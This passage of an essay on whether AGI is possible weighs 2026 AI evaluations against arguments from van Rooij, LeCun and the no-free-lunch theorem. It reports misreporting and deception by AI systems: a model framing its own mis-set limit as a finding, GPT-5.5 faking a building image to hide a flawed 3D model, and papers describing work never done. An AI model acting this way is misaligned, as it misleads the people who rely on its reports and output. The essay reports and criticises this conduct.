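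Models also have trouble picking up a style from examples. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and asked for a new one. It produced a chart cluttered with information, while one of Epoch's designers produced a simple one. The gap between humans and machines is even wider for robots. Human workers can do many different tasks and learn new ones easily, but according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), nobody has worked out how to give robots the same flexibility.

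### Doing a whole job

Researchers at Epoch test AI models on tasks from the researchers' own jobs, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles, and grade the results by the standard they expect of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, with an average of 82%. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

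In the October round, Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A new employee might also set the limit too low, but would probably notice the mistake before presenting the failures as a finding.

The score of zero slightly understates the models' ability, because Epoch drops tasks that they can do. It removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first tries, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps doing this, the score will stay at zero until it runs out of tasks to include.

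Tests with other people's work give similar results. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare AI's work on 240 real freelance projects with work by paid professionals. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best system's work was at least as good on 16.1% of projects, and that the best result less than eight months earlier was 2.5%. Another test uses work that takes several weeks and draws on information scattered across thousands of emails, messages and other files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model in mid-2026 met every requirement on only 3% of tasks.

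Current models fall short of AGI as defined here. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but his definition only requires a system to be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He still finds important areas where the model is well behind experts.

#### Wrong in exponentially many situations

The failures on long tasks don't necessarily confirm the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that AI systems will always be wrong in exponentially many situations, because a system can be wrong in that many situations and still hardly ever be wrong. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> situations that take 1,000 bits to describe, which is only a sentence or two of text. A system that made a mistake in one in a billion of them would be wrong in about 2<sup>970</sup>. That error rate would be too low for anyone to notice, and people surely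 make mistakes more often.

Van Rooij and colleagues also make a claim that is easier to test, that performance "cannot scale up" to situations as complex as real ones. Models do get worse as tasks get longer, but an accumulation of small errors is a simpler explanation than intractability. If a task has 100 requirements and a system meets each of them 97% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all of them on only 5% of tasks. Raising the 97% to 99.9% would raise the 5% to 90%. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index fits this explanation better than it fits a barrier, though eight months of progress can't rule out a barrier further on.

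### Mimics and decoys

People who think AGI is impossible usually respond to impressive results by saying that the machine is only imitating intelligence. Jaeger calls this mimicry, and van Rooij and colleagues call current systems decoys.

There is good evidence that AI models sometimes produce decoys in the ordinary sense. On an architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. The evaluators could catch this only by inspecting the 3D model. AI judges gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high.

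In another example, reported by Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and got 135 papers. None met all the conditions set by the scientists who had posed the problems, and 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, in most cases because they described work the system hadn't done. An AI system did the checking, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time. Even so, a person who read these papers quickly would have greatly overestimated the systems.

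The Riemann proof is different because Lean's kernel would have rejected it for one false step among its 17 million lines, however confidently it was written. As with the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, there was also no earlier proof to copy.

A real machine could not do well at everything purely by imitation, because there are too many possibilities to store a reply for each. It would have to work out most of its replies. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of a certain length, and so does as well as a person just by looking things up. If there were only ten sensible things to say at each of 100 points, that machine would have to store 10<sup>100</sup> conversations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

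Calling a system's behavior "mimicry" can also mean that the system lacks understanding or goals of its own. Like Searle's point about the Chinese room, that claim is about what goes on inside the system. It sets no limit on performance, so no performance could count against it.

Van Rooij and colleagues are making a claim about behaviour. They say that rigorous tests would quickly expose any current system as unlike a person, and that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". If they say this about every test a machine passes, no result could count against them. They could avoid this problem by saying in advance which test they would accept. It might use new, unpublished tasks from many occupations, with human work mixed in so that the graders don't know which is which. Systems that kept passing such tests wouldn't be decoys in any sense that affects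 performance. Their view would gain support if progress stopped for many years despite far more computing power, or if machines kept failing whenever somebody changed an unimportant detail.

### Is human intelligence general?

Another objection is that nobody can build a machine with general intelligence because general intelligence does not exist, even in people. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said that human intelligence is highly specialised. In his view, evolution fitted our minds to a narrow range of problems, and we think our intelligence is general only because we can't imagine the problems we can't solve.

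Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

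LeCun answered with a calculation. The nerve from the eye to the brain has about a million fibres. Suppose each is either on or off, and the brain has to give a yes-or-no answer to each pattern, such as whether it shows a cat. Two fibres would give four patterns and 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, possible rules for answering. A million fibres give 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> patterns, and the number of rules is 2 raised to that power. LeCun estimated that describing all the connections in a brain takes at most 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, so brains can follow at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> different rules, a vanishingly small fraction of the total.

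The calculation is right, but almost all the rules that brains can't follow are useless. They answer yes or no to each pattern with no regularity, so the only way to describe such a rule is to list its answer to every pattern.

LeCun himself said the disagreement was largely about words. AGI only has to match people, not solve every possible problem. If people are specialised, AGI is narrower than its name suggests and probably easier to reach.

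#### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published the theorem behind this dispute in two versions, one about learning in 1996 and one about search, with William Macready, in 1997. Roughly, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose someone has watched the sun rise on three mornings and wants to predict the fourth. Each morning the sun either rises or doesn't, so there are 16 possible sequences for four mornings. Only two begin with three sunrises, one in which the sun rises again and one in which it doesn't. If all 16 sequences are equally likely, predicting a sunrise and predicting darkness each have a 50% chance of being right. Watching a thousand sunrises wouldn't help, because there would still be one sequence in which the sun rises the next morning and one in which it doesn't.

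This seems to show that no machine can be good at learning in general, but it applies equally to people and to evolution, so it can't show that people can do something machines can't. It also depends on treating all possible sequences as equally likely, and nearly all of them are patternless. Of all the sequences of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, fewer than one in a million have a description even 3% shorter than the sequence itself. The real world has patterns, such as the sun rising every day, and people who learn from the past do much better than people who expect the opposite of what has happened before.

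A learning method therefore has to suit the regularities of this world, but the theorem leaves open how many methods that takes. If each kind of problem needed its own, people would have to build a separate machine for every job. The evidence so far suggests that one method can work for many kinds of problems. Understanding Robots reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model, was briefly the top-rated model on a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models designed specifically for robots.
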